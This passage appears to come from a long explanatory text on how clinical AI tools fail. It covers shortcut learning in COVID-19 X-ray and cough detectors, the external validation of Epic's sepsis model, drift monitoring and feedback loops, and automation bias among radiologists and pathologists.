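The edits give the most direct evidence. For one uninfected patient, the network put the chance of COVID-19 at about one in a million. When the researchers pasted in the side marker from an infected patient's X-ray, the figure rose to about 50%. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it as much. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the odds several hundredfold, because infected patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the training images. We can't tell from these individual examples how often a marker decided the outcome, but they show that the stated probabilities meant little. The network was trained on only about 250 images of the disease, far too few to justify a risk of one in a million.

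*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published detectors, COVID-Net, DarkCovidNet and CoroNet. All had c-statistics above 0.93 on COVIDx, a public image collection widely used for COVID-19 detectors. They misclassified many patients on images from outside that collection, and couldn't separate the diagnoses on X-rays from a hospital trust. Clinicians reviewed 500 of the heat maps from the COVIDx test and found that they often emphasized bones and soft tissue. One such map accompanied a correct diagnosis with a stated probability of 94%, so a clinician who checked only the diagnosis would not have noticed a problem.

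COVID-Net had reached several hospitals, but according to the Allen School, it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent because hospitals had laboratory tests.

### When an outside test misses the shortcut

External validation exposed these detectors' flaws, but it can miss a shortcut that works in many hospitals. Staff often X-ray very sick patients from the front because they can't stand with their chest against the detector plate, as other patients do. The difference is visible in the image, so a network can use it as a sign of severe illness. The clinician already knows that the patient can't stand, so a network relying on this shortcut would add no information.

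DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify an X-ray's angle and the patient's sex almost as well at new hospitals as at the hospitals that supplied the training images. They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their detectors' performance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the detectors relied on angle or sex, so the share is unknown.

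Pooling data from several hospitals can also create a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a pre-pandemic study, combined X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. A rule that ignored the images and gave each patient the average rate for their hospital had a c-statistic of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems, and 0.815 at a third. The pooled score was high partly because the network could rank many of the patients just by telling the hospitals apart.

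Excellent results on images from the collections a detector was trained on should make a reader suspicious. In *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning*, detectors did best on such images and outperformed radiologists on them. The detectors may have learned quirks of each collection that the radiologists had no reason to learn.

In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, DeGrave and Janizek mainly advised that every participating hospital should contribute data from both infected and uninfected patients. There is some evidence that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks trained to detect particular shortcuts and found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in the COVIDx dataset. It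 found no such differences in three datasets compiled by medical professionals, though these could still contain shortcuts that the networks could not detect.

Training detectors on other chest X-rays first may also help. Haynes found that detectors trained this way lost much less performance on new collections, and depended less on areas outside the lungs, than detectors first trained on everyday photographs.

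Detectors that rely less on shortcuts may have lower scores. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes one that had c-statistics of 0.79 to 0.82 on four clinical datasets, with hardly any drop outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. At a fixed threshold, it detected only 45% to 52% of infected patients. Some infected people have no visible signs on an X-ray, so a detector that doesn't use shortcuts can't find every case. Moderate scores can also drop on new patients. The score of the model in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent group.

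### Recordings of 67,842 people

Research on sound recordings suggests that the shortage of images did not cause the failures. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that software could detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 of them gave a performance score above 0.90. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study had reported accuracy of up to 98.5%, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Study shows lack of reliability*.

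*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) used far more data than the X-ray teams had. The researchers collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results as part of the British government's pandemic response, and 23,514 of those people were infected. Their best model used recordings of people reading a sentence aloud and had a c-statistic of 0.846.

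The problem was how the study had recruited people. Many volunteers came from the national testing service, where most people had taken a test because they felt ill. As a result, 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. Asking "Do you have any symptoms?" would have given a c-statistic of 0.85, as good as the software's.

The researchers then matched each infected volunteer in the test with an uninfected one of similar age, the same gender and the same symptoms, which left 907 of each. The c-statistic fell to 0.619. Training the model on matched volunteers as well raised it only to 0.635.

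The matched figure measures what the recording adds to the questionnaire, not accuracy in the general population. Matching is a severe test, and it arguably removes part of what the software is supposed to detect, because COVID-19 causes coughs and a model that detects one has picked up something relevant. But a person with a cough can report it without any software.

Coppock and colleagues also built a test group with a more realistic mix of ages and symptoms. In one version, where 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, a model using only symptoms and demographic details scored 0.757. Adding the recordings raised this to 0.787. The improvement was small, though too large to be chance. The researchers suspect that unmeasured differences between the groups explain some of what the recordings still predicted after matching.

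### Why more of the same data doesn't help

The volunteers' symptoms show how a large skewed sample differs from a small random one. In the study, volunteers with symptoms had about 70 times the odds of infection of those without. If, as the researchers assumed, 65% of infected people and 20% of others in the general population have symptoms, the correct figure is about 7.

If a team had recruited only 500 volunteers in the same way, its estimate would have had a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 160. With all 67,842 volunteers, the interval narrows to roughly 65 to 75, but the estimate is still ten times too high. Models bootstrapped from the larger study would give similar predictions, and the effective sample size behind each prediction would be large, even though the volunteers were unrepresentative.

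More data helps if it breaks the link between the disease and the shortcut. Adding a thousand X-rays of infected patients from journal figures would leave the link intact, but adding a few hundred X-rays of infected patients from the hospital that supplied the uninfected patients' X-rays could weaken it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that shortcut learning is not confined to COVID-19 and that adding data doesn't necessarily reduce it.

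### Patients who are scarce in the training data

A dataset can represent most patients well but include too few from one group, and the resulting errors barely affect average performance. If a group makes up 2% of a test set and the tool is wrong about every member, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

Unrepresentative images are also a problem in skin cancer detection, because public collections of skin images contain few pictures of dark skin. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) tested three existing models on 656 images from similar numbers of patients with light and dark skin. All three did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. The best of them had a c-statistic of 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57, not far from guessing, on the darkest. Each of these two groups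 included only about 50 cancers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The performance gap between light and dark skin closed when the researchers trained the models further on some of the new images. But the retraining and test images came from the same collection, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to another clinic. A shortage of dark-skin images may not be the only cause of the gap. Dermatologists did worse on dark skin too, and their judgments often serve as labels in training data.

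### Checklists for catching these faults

Four current checklists for studies of this kind cover different stages of the work. None sets a single minimum number of patients for all models.

| Checklist | Purpose | Sample size | Representativeness | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting how a prediction model was built or tested | Authors justify it | Authors describe the data sources and how representative they are | Authors report it among the performance measures |
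| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the risk of bias in a prediction study | Reviewers judge whether it was adequate | Reviewers judge whether the patients and data were suitable | Reviewers judge whether the authors assessed it properly |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting a test of diagnostic accuracy | Authors state the intended size and how they chose it | Authors describe how they selected patients and data | Not a focus; the main measures are sensitivity and specificity |
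| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting a first, small trial in live care | Authors explain how they decided the number of patients | Authors describe the patients and the clinicians using the tool | Not a focus |

These checklists could expose problems in the detector that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt from American and online images. Under TRIPOD+AI, its developers would have to justify training on about 250 images of COVID-19, explain why journal figures represent the patients in an emergency department, and report performance with confidence intervals. The internal test contained only about 30 images of the disease, while a common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the condition. Under STARD-AI, the developers would have to state how patients entered the test, which would reveal that the infected and uninfected groups came from different places.

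TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI are guides to reporting, so a developer could answer all of this candidly and still have a useless detector. PROBAST+AI is for judging the study itself, and a reviewer using it would have good grounds to rate the detector at high risk of bias for its choice of patients and its analysis. When Roberts and colleagues applied the older PROBAST, they treated fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as too few and rated 45 of the 61 papers at high risk of bias for their choice of patients.

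DECIDE-AI would apply only if a hospital tried the detector in live care. It calls for reporting how often clinicians agreed with the tool and why they departed from its advice, which the other three largely leave out.

No checklist would have revealed the side markers. Roberts and colleagues couldn't judge bias in the predictors for 38 of the 61 papers, because a deep network extracts its own features from an image and nobody knows what they are. A reviewer can see that two groups of patients came from different sources and that a shortcut is therefore likely, but finding the shortcut takes experiments like the marker swap.

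### Whether authors follow them

Compliance was poor before the current versions appeared. In the COVID-19 review, 215 of 254 deep-learning papers failed at least one of the items that the reviewers considered essential in CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. The most common omission, in 132 papers, was an explanation of how the final model was chosen. Even among the 37 deep-learning papers that passed, 26 didn't report the demographics of their training and test groups, and 23 gave no confidence intervals. Of 24 papers using older machine-learning methods, 4 reported calibration.

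The problem extends beyond imaging. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 606 COVID-19 prognostic models that rated 545 at high risk of bias.

Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine-learning articles from 2010 to 2023 and found that 3.7% mentioned external validation. They searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, so they will have missed studies that mentioned an external test only in the main text. Of the 239 articles they found, 232 came from the last five years. That suggests growing interest, although the number of machine-learning papers was also rising fast. All this evidence predates TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI and STARD-AI, so it can't show whether the new versions have helped.

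## A sepsis alert that performed worse in hospitals than its maker reported

Few if any hospitals used the COVID-19 detectors to guide treatment, but hundreds of American hospitals were running the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers published a test of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It is hard to recognize early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

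Epic Systems released the sepsis model in 2018 as part of its electronic health record software. The first version is a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, like the heart-attack model. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses its own threshold for alerts.

### The Michigan test

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They used records of 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019. The patient had sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's c-statistic was 0.63. Epic's documents had put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

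At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts on 18% of patients and missed 67% of the sepsis cases, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports. These figures are enough to work out how often an alert was right:

- The model missed about 1,710 of the 2,552 cases and caught about 840.
- It raised alerts in 18% of 38,455 hospitalizations, or about 6,920.
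- The positive predictive value was therefore 840 / 6,920, or about 12%.

A hospital that flagged 18% of its patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, and 7% of its alerts would have been correct. The model did only slightly better. It also added little to what the staff already knew. It flagged patients who had not received antibiotics in time in only about 180 sepsis cases, or 7% of the total.

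### Learning from the clinicians' own suspicions

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the way Epic developed the model. The developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. They also dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis.

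A sepsis model can look better in a test than it should when its inputs include doctors' treatment decisions. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. Antibiotics were among the first version's inputs, so the score may jump at 2:15. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5 p.m., a test that counts every score before then will record a warning almost three hours early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. The antibiotic order is a shortcut, much like the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

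The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. It also used a different definition of sepsis and different patients, so the university's article goes too far in saying that leaving out those scores caused the whole drop to 0.63. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it measured something that matters less to hospitals and patients.

### Epic's reply

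Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It also said their threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms.

The point about false alarms is correct, but a higher threshold could only have increased the number of missed cases. It would not have changed the c-statistic, which covers all thresholds. Epic later responded to a study that found its alerts less timely. This time it said that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most customers did, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Epic added that its model had been the most accurate of the scores in that study. Both replies about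 the threshold are true, but when a model ranks patients poorly, a hospital has to choose between fewer false alarms and earlier warnings.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures. That access did not help outside researchers, and the Michigan team had complained about confidential performance documents that no independent reviewer had checked.

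### What later tests found

The sepsis model also performed worse than Epic reported at hospitals outside Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Three of them tested the first version of the sepsis model, at 11 sites, and its average c-statistic was 0.65. The results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at every site. Epic's tool for predicting deterioration on the ward came much closer to the company's own results, averaging 0.79 against 0.80 in Epic's tests.

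Nine of the 11 sites were hospitals in a single network. The c-statistics were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two sites where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest sepsis rates. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. This is probably because very sick patients have abnormal blood pressure and lab results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes them harder to rank by their risk of sepsis.

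According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that these studies mostly concerned its first-generation models. That is fair, but more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

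*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested locally tuned copies of Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The c-statistics ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version did better than the old one at every site, but comparing it with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the progress, because the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on these same patients.

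False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If every alert is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The software also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

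A high c-statistic can also depend on which patients are included. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and found a c-statistic of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, hardly any of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where those with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart, the figure was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no such difference.

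The model's measured accuracy also depends on how its predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analyzed 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in two ways. The usual method, which takes one high score per patient, gave a c-statistic of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a clinician needs to know when an alert appears. The c-statistic fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, which may account for part of the drop. At the four systems that had retrained it, Wong and colleagues found c-statistics of 0.75 to 0.85 when they counted every prediction with a 12-hour limit.

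### One model that traveled well and one that didn't

Other sepsis models have had very different results in new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* that Duke University's Sepsis Watch did well in Ohio. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues report that a neural network trained on American intensive care records did badly in Berlin.

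| | Sepsis Watch | Network tested in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| New setting | Four emergency departments at Summa Health, Ohio | Eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital |
| Test data | 205,005 encounters, 2020–2021 | 40,132 stays, 2012–2021 |
| Part of the stay tested | First 36 hours | Up to 7 days |
| C-statistic | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.67, down from 0.84 on American patients |

The setting helps explain why Sepsis Watch scored so high. When Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's new version in different parts of the same hospitals, it scored 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. But the setting can't explain the drop in Berlin, because the network's training data also came from intensive care.

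The definition of infection did change in Berlin. The Berlin data lacked the laboratory cultures included in the American data, so the researchers inferred an infection when a patient had received antibiotics for at least three days. About a quarter of the American sepsis patients had not been on antibiotics that long, so part of the drop in performance may reflect the different definition.

The network may also have depended on American practice because its inputs included markers for missing measurements. If doctors order a test only when they are worried, the order is evidence of their concern, but it isn't in a unit that tests everyone. The network had beaten a logistic regression on American patients, yet in Berlin the simpler model matched or beat it in some comparisons, which would make sense if the network had learned more habits specific to American hospitals. At a threshold that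 caught 80% of cases, false alarms for patients without sepsis roughly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.55 an hour.

None of this shows which difference mattered most, because the researchers did not change them one at a time. The Sepsis Watch result also needs some caution. According to the disclosures in an earlier version of the paper by Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, several of the Duke researchers had written software licensed to companies. One of those companies employed three of their co-authors. Most alarms would also have been false, even with c-statistics above 0.9. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value across thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25.

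### Testing a model locally

Since performance varies this much, Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before using it. The software scores real patients but hides the scores, which the hospital later compares with the patients' diagnoses. Dutta and colleagues tested the new Epic model this way. Many hospitals skip this step. It also takes time, because where 3% of patients develop sepsis, a test with 100 cases needs more than 3,000 hospital stays.

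A silent test also lets the hospital set its own threshold. To catch 60% of cases with the new Epic model, the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

If a model ranks patients well but misstates their risks, the hospital can recalibrate it by converting its stated risks into more accurate ones. Suppose that 10% of patients with a stated risk of 20% turn out to have sepsis. Their stated odds are 1 to 4 and their actual odds are 1 to 9, so the hospital could multiply every patient's odds by 4/9, which would change a stated risk of 50% to 31%. This simple correction needs little data, but it leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it could not have raised the Michigan c-statistic of 0.63. Raising it would require new weights or a new model.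 Retraining needs much more data (Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for its new version) and brings back the risk of overfitting.

### Watching for drift

A model that passes its local test can still get worse later, which is called drift. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. It got worse when COVID-19 changed inputs such as patients' breathing rates and how they arrived at the hospital.

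Feng and colleagues recommend that hospitals track the model's inputs, how often the outcome occurs, and the relationship between the two. Inputs are the easiest to track because they are available immediately. If the average blood pressure in the records suddenly changes, the cause may be new equipment or a different group of patients, and someone can investigate before any diagnoses are confirmed. But a change in inputs doesn't prove that predictions have become worse, so the hospital also has to compare predictions with outcomes.

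Performance also varies by chance from week to week. Factories have long used control charts to separate such noise from a real change, and hospitals can do the same. One common type, the CUSUM chart, adds up small deviations. Suppose a sepsis model normally misses 10 cases a week. Each week, the hospital adds the number of missed cases to a running total and subtracts 12, but never lets the total fall below zero. It investigates if the total passes 10. A single bad week with 18 missed cases raises the total from zero to 6, and three normal weeks bring it back to zero. If the model starts missing 15 cases every week, the total rises by 3 a week and passes 10 in the fourth week.

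In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a chart of this kind detected a change in a blood-pressure model after five more patients. Real changes may be subtler. A stricter limit reduces false warnings but slows detection. Dutta and colleagues checked their model's performance weekly for five and a half months, a short period, and found no drift.

Monitoring would not necessarily have exposed the problem in Michigan. A monitoring chart compares a model's current performance with its past performance, so a model that has performed poorly from the first day can look stable.

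### How a useful alert can appear to fail

These charts depend on knowing the true outcomes, which often arrive late. A hospital that uses a model to predict 30-day survival has to wait a month to check each prediction. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier outcome as well, such as survival at five days, to get a quicker warning.

A harder problem is that clinicians act on alerts, and when they prevent the predicted illness, the model looks less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a "victim of its own success". Suppose a model predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop it without extra treatment. Ten more patients develop it without being flagged. The model's sensitivity is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its positive predictive value is 30%. If staff respond to the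 alerts and prevent 20 of the 30 cases, the records will contain 10 cases among the flagged patients and 10 among the others. The measured sensitivity drops to 50% and the positive predictive value to 10%, although the model is as good as before.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated this effect by simulating extra treatment in a published model's data. The more often clinicians treated flagged patients, and the better the treatment worked, the lower the c-statistic fell. A hospital that mistook this drop for a failure of the model might stop using a useful tool. Or it might retrain the model on the new records, which would lead it to rate patients like those its alerts had saved as low risk.

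The bias can also go the other way. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help produce the diagnosis it predicted, which makes the alert look more accurate. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.

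The cleanest remedy is to hide the alerts for a random group of patients and measure performance in that group. Hiding alerts is hard to justify once staff rely on them. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without the alerts, but their method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also handles only one prediction per patient, while the Epic model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

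Hospitals can't tell from a disappointing c-statistic alone whether an alert is worth having, but they can also look at whether care improved. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared emergency visits by children before and after two sites introduced an alert. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported, yet children with sepsis received their first dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. They received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though that difference could have been chance, and there was no clear change in deaths. Other changes at the hospitals over those three years may have contributed, so the study is only modest evidence that the alert helped.

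### Responding to frequent false alarms

In Michigan, a clinician who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time. Dismissing alerts out of habit is therefore understandable, but it means relying too little on the software in the other 12% of cases, when a delay could be deadly. Checking every alert, however, leads to unnecessary tests and antibiotics and takes time away from other patients.

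*Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* defines alert fatigue as responding inadequately to alerts because they are frequent and burdensome. The Michigan researchers warned of alert fatigue but did not measure how clinicians reacted to the alerts they counted. Their figures show that the conditions for it were present, but not how many true alerts the staff ignored.

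Hospitals can make alerts less intrusive. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that a pop-up clinicians must close before continuing can prompt quick action, while a score on a dashboard interrupts nobody but is easier to overlook. Hospitals can also mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. In Berlin, a four-hour pause would have reduced the alarms for patients without sepsis from 0.55 to 0.14 an hour.

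But muting can backfire. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause at Tufts, the hour-by-hour c-statistic fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suspect that early false alarms had silenced the software while some patients were developing sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse or a team review the alerts at the bedside, which could spare doctors many false alarms, though someone still has to check each patient.

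## Radiologists shown wrong AI suggestions on mammograms

Clinicians may start to ignore software that gives mostly false alarms, but they also risk no longer checking software that is usually right. To study this second risk, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

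### Twelve wrong suggestions

The radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that runs from no abnormality to a very likely cancer. Doctors use the category, which isn't a diagnosis, to decide what to do next, such as taking a biopsy. The AI suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

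| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, an inexperienced reader typically got 2 or 3 of the 12 mammograms right, and a very experienced one got 5 or 6. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, inexperienced readers gave a median rating of 9 out of 10 for the AI's accuracy and 2 out of 10 for their own skill.

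Even a radiologist who knew that the supposed AI's first 10 suggestions were all correct would have had only weak evidence that it was reliable, because 10 correct suggestions can't rule out a true accuracy of 70%. It was right on exactly 70% of the next 40.

The readers relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Even when its suggestion was correct, they chose a different category about a fifth of the time. If the averages in the table hold for the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of them, while accepting every suggestion would have made them right on 70%.

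The experiment can't show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused. Nobody read the mammograms without AI, and the last two columns of the table describe different mammograms, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, says that accuracy fell, which suggests a before-and-after comparison that the researchers did not make.

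Other features of the design could have biased the results in either direction. The AI was invented, so its mistakes may have been unlike those of real software. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, which might have made attentive readers more wary and less deferential than they would be with a more reliable tool. On the other hand, readers may have been less careful because their answers could not harm a patient. The 45.5% is also a rough estimate because the study had only five very experienced readers.

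### The same mammograms with and without AI

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the British breast screening program read the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software marking suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about 10) without AI and 39% (5 or 6) with it. In eye-tracking data, readers fixated slightly less often on these images when they had the AI (0.44 times per second, down from 0.47), but that difference seems too small to explain the drop by itself.

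False prompts did less harm, and readers' specificity on the 14 cancer-free cases that the software had flagged rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which 6 of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only 2 did so with the AI, even though it displayed three prompts. The prompts' low suspicion scores (35%, 35% and 10%) may have reassured the readers.

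The readers may have become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, which would also explain why they found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Having half of them start with the AI would have tested this. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists further limitations, including the use of one company's software and the readers' limited experience with AI. The cases were also atypical. Two thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in ordinary screening, and the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

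### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI's estimates on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of genetic test.

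In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. In another 29, a correct estimate led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

The 7% is not directly comparable with the mammography results because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, where no harmful reversal was possible. If one had been possible in only 100 assessments, the 38 reversals would be a rate of 38%. Some experts might also have changed their answers after two weeks without any AI, and the study had no control group to measure this.

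The AI improved the estimates on average, even though it led to more harmful reversals than helpful ones. Without time pressure, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. Suppose, for example, that an image contains 30% tumor cells and an expert estimates 60%, which is on the correct side of the cutoff. If an AI estimate of 22% persuades her to change her answer to 23%, her error shrinks from 30 points to 7, but her answer is now on the wrong side of the cutoff.

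For half the images in each round, the experts had only 10 seconds. Harmful reversals were no more common under time pressure (19 in each condition), but the errors in those cases were larger, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. The experts also moved further toward the AI's estimates, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to rule out a moderate change in frequency, and a countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

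Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. The researchers' statistical model estimates a difference of nearly 0.2 on the same scale between the most and least experienced groups, though only two participants had less than five years' experience. Experts who were more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more.

### What a radiologist can learn from using a tool

Even a radiologist who uses an AI every day needs a long time to learn how far to trust it in screening, because cancers are rare. If she reads 5,000 mammograms a year and 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer, she will see about 30 cancers a year. An AI with a sensitivity of 90% would miss 3 of them on average, and one with a sensitivity of 80% would miss 6.

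Chance can easily hide the difference between the two tools. The better tool would miss 6 or more cancers in about 7% of years, and the worse one would miss 3 or fewer in about 12%. If the radiologist counts 27 of 30 cancers found by a tool, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. She would need roughly 100 cancers, or more than three years of data, to tell the tools apart with reasonable confidence.

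Over time, a radiologist might end up using a different AI tool under the same name. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software whose maker released ten updates in about 20 months and changed the underlying AI models three times.

The radiologist also learns of some misses much later than others. If someone flags a lesion, a biopsy soon shows whether it is cancer. A cancer that both she and the AI miss goes undetected until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, perhaps two years later. Until then, the AI appears more sensitive than it is. Suppose an AI with 80% sensitivity finds 24 of the 30 cancers and she agrees with it on all of them. If she does as badly on the other 6 as the readers in Taib and colleagues' study did with AI, she will catch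 about 2. At the end of the year she knows of 26 cancers, 24 of which the AI found, so its sensitivity appears to be 92%. A second radiologist reading the same images would find some of the other 4, but not necessarily all.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends writing a line about every disagreement with the AI, so that after a year a department knows where the tool fails on its own patients. The log could show that certain kinds of image cause repeated errors, but it can't include cancers that neither the radiologist nor the AI noticed.

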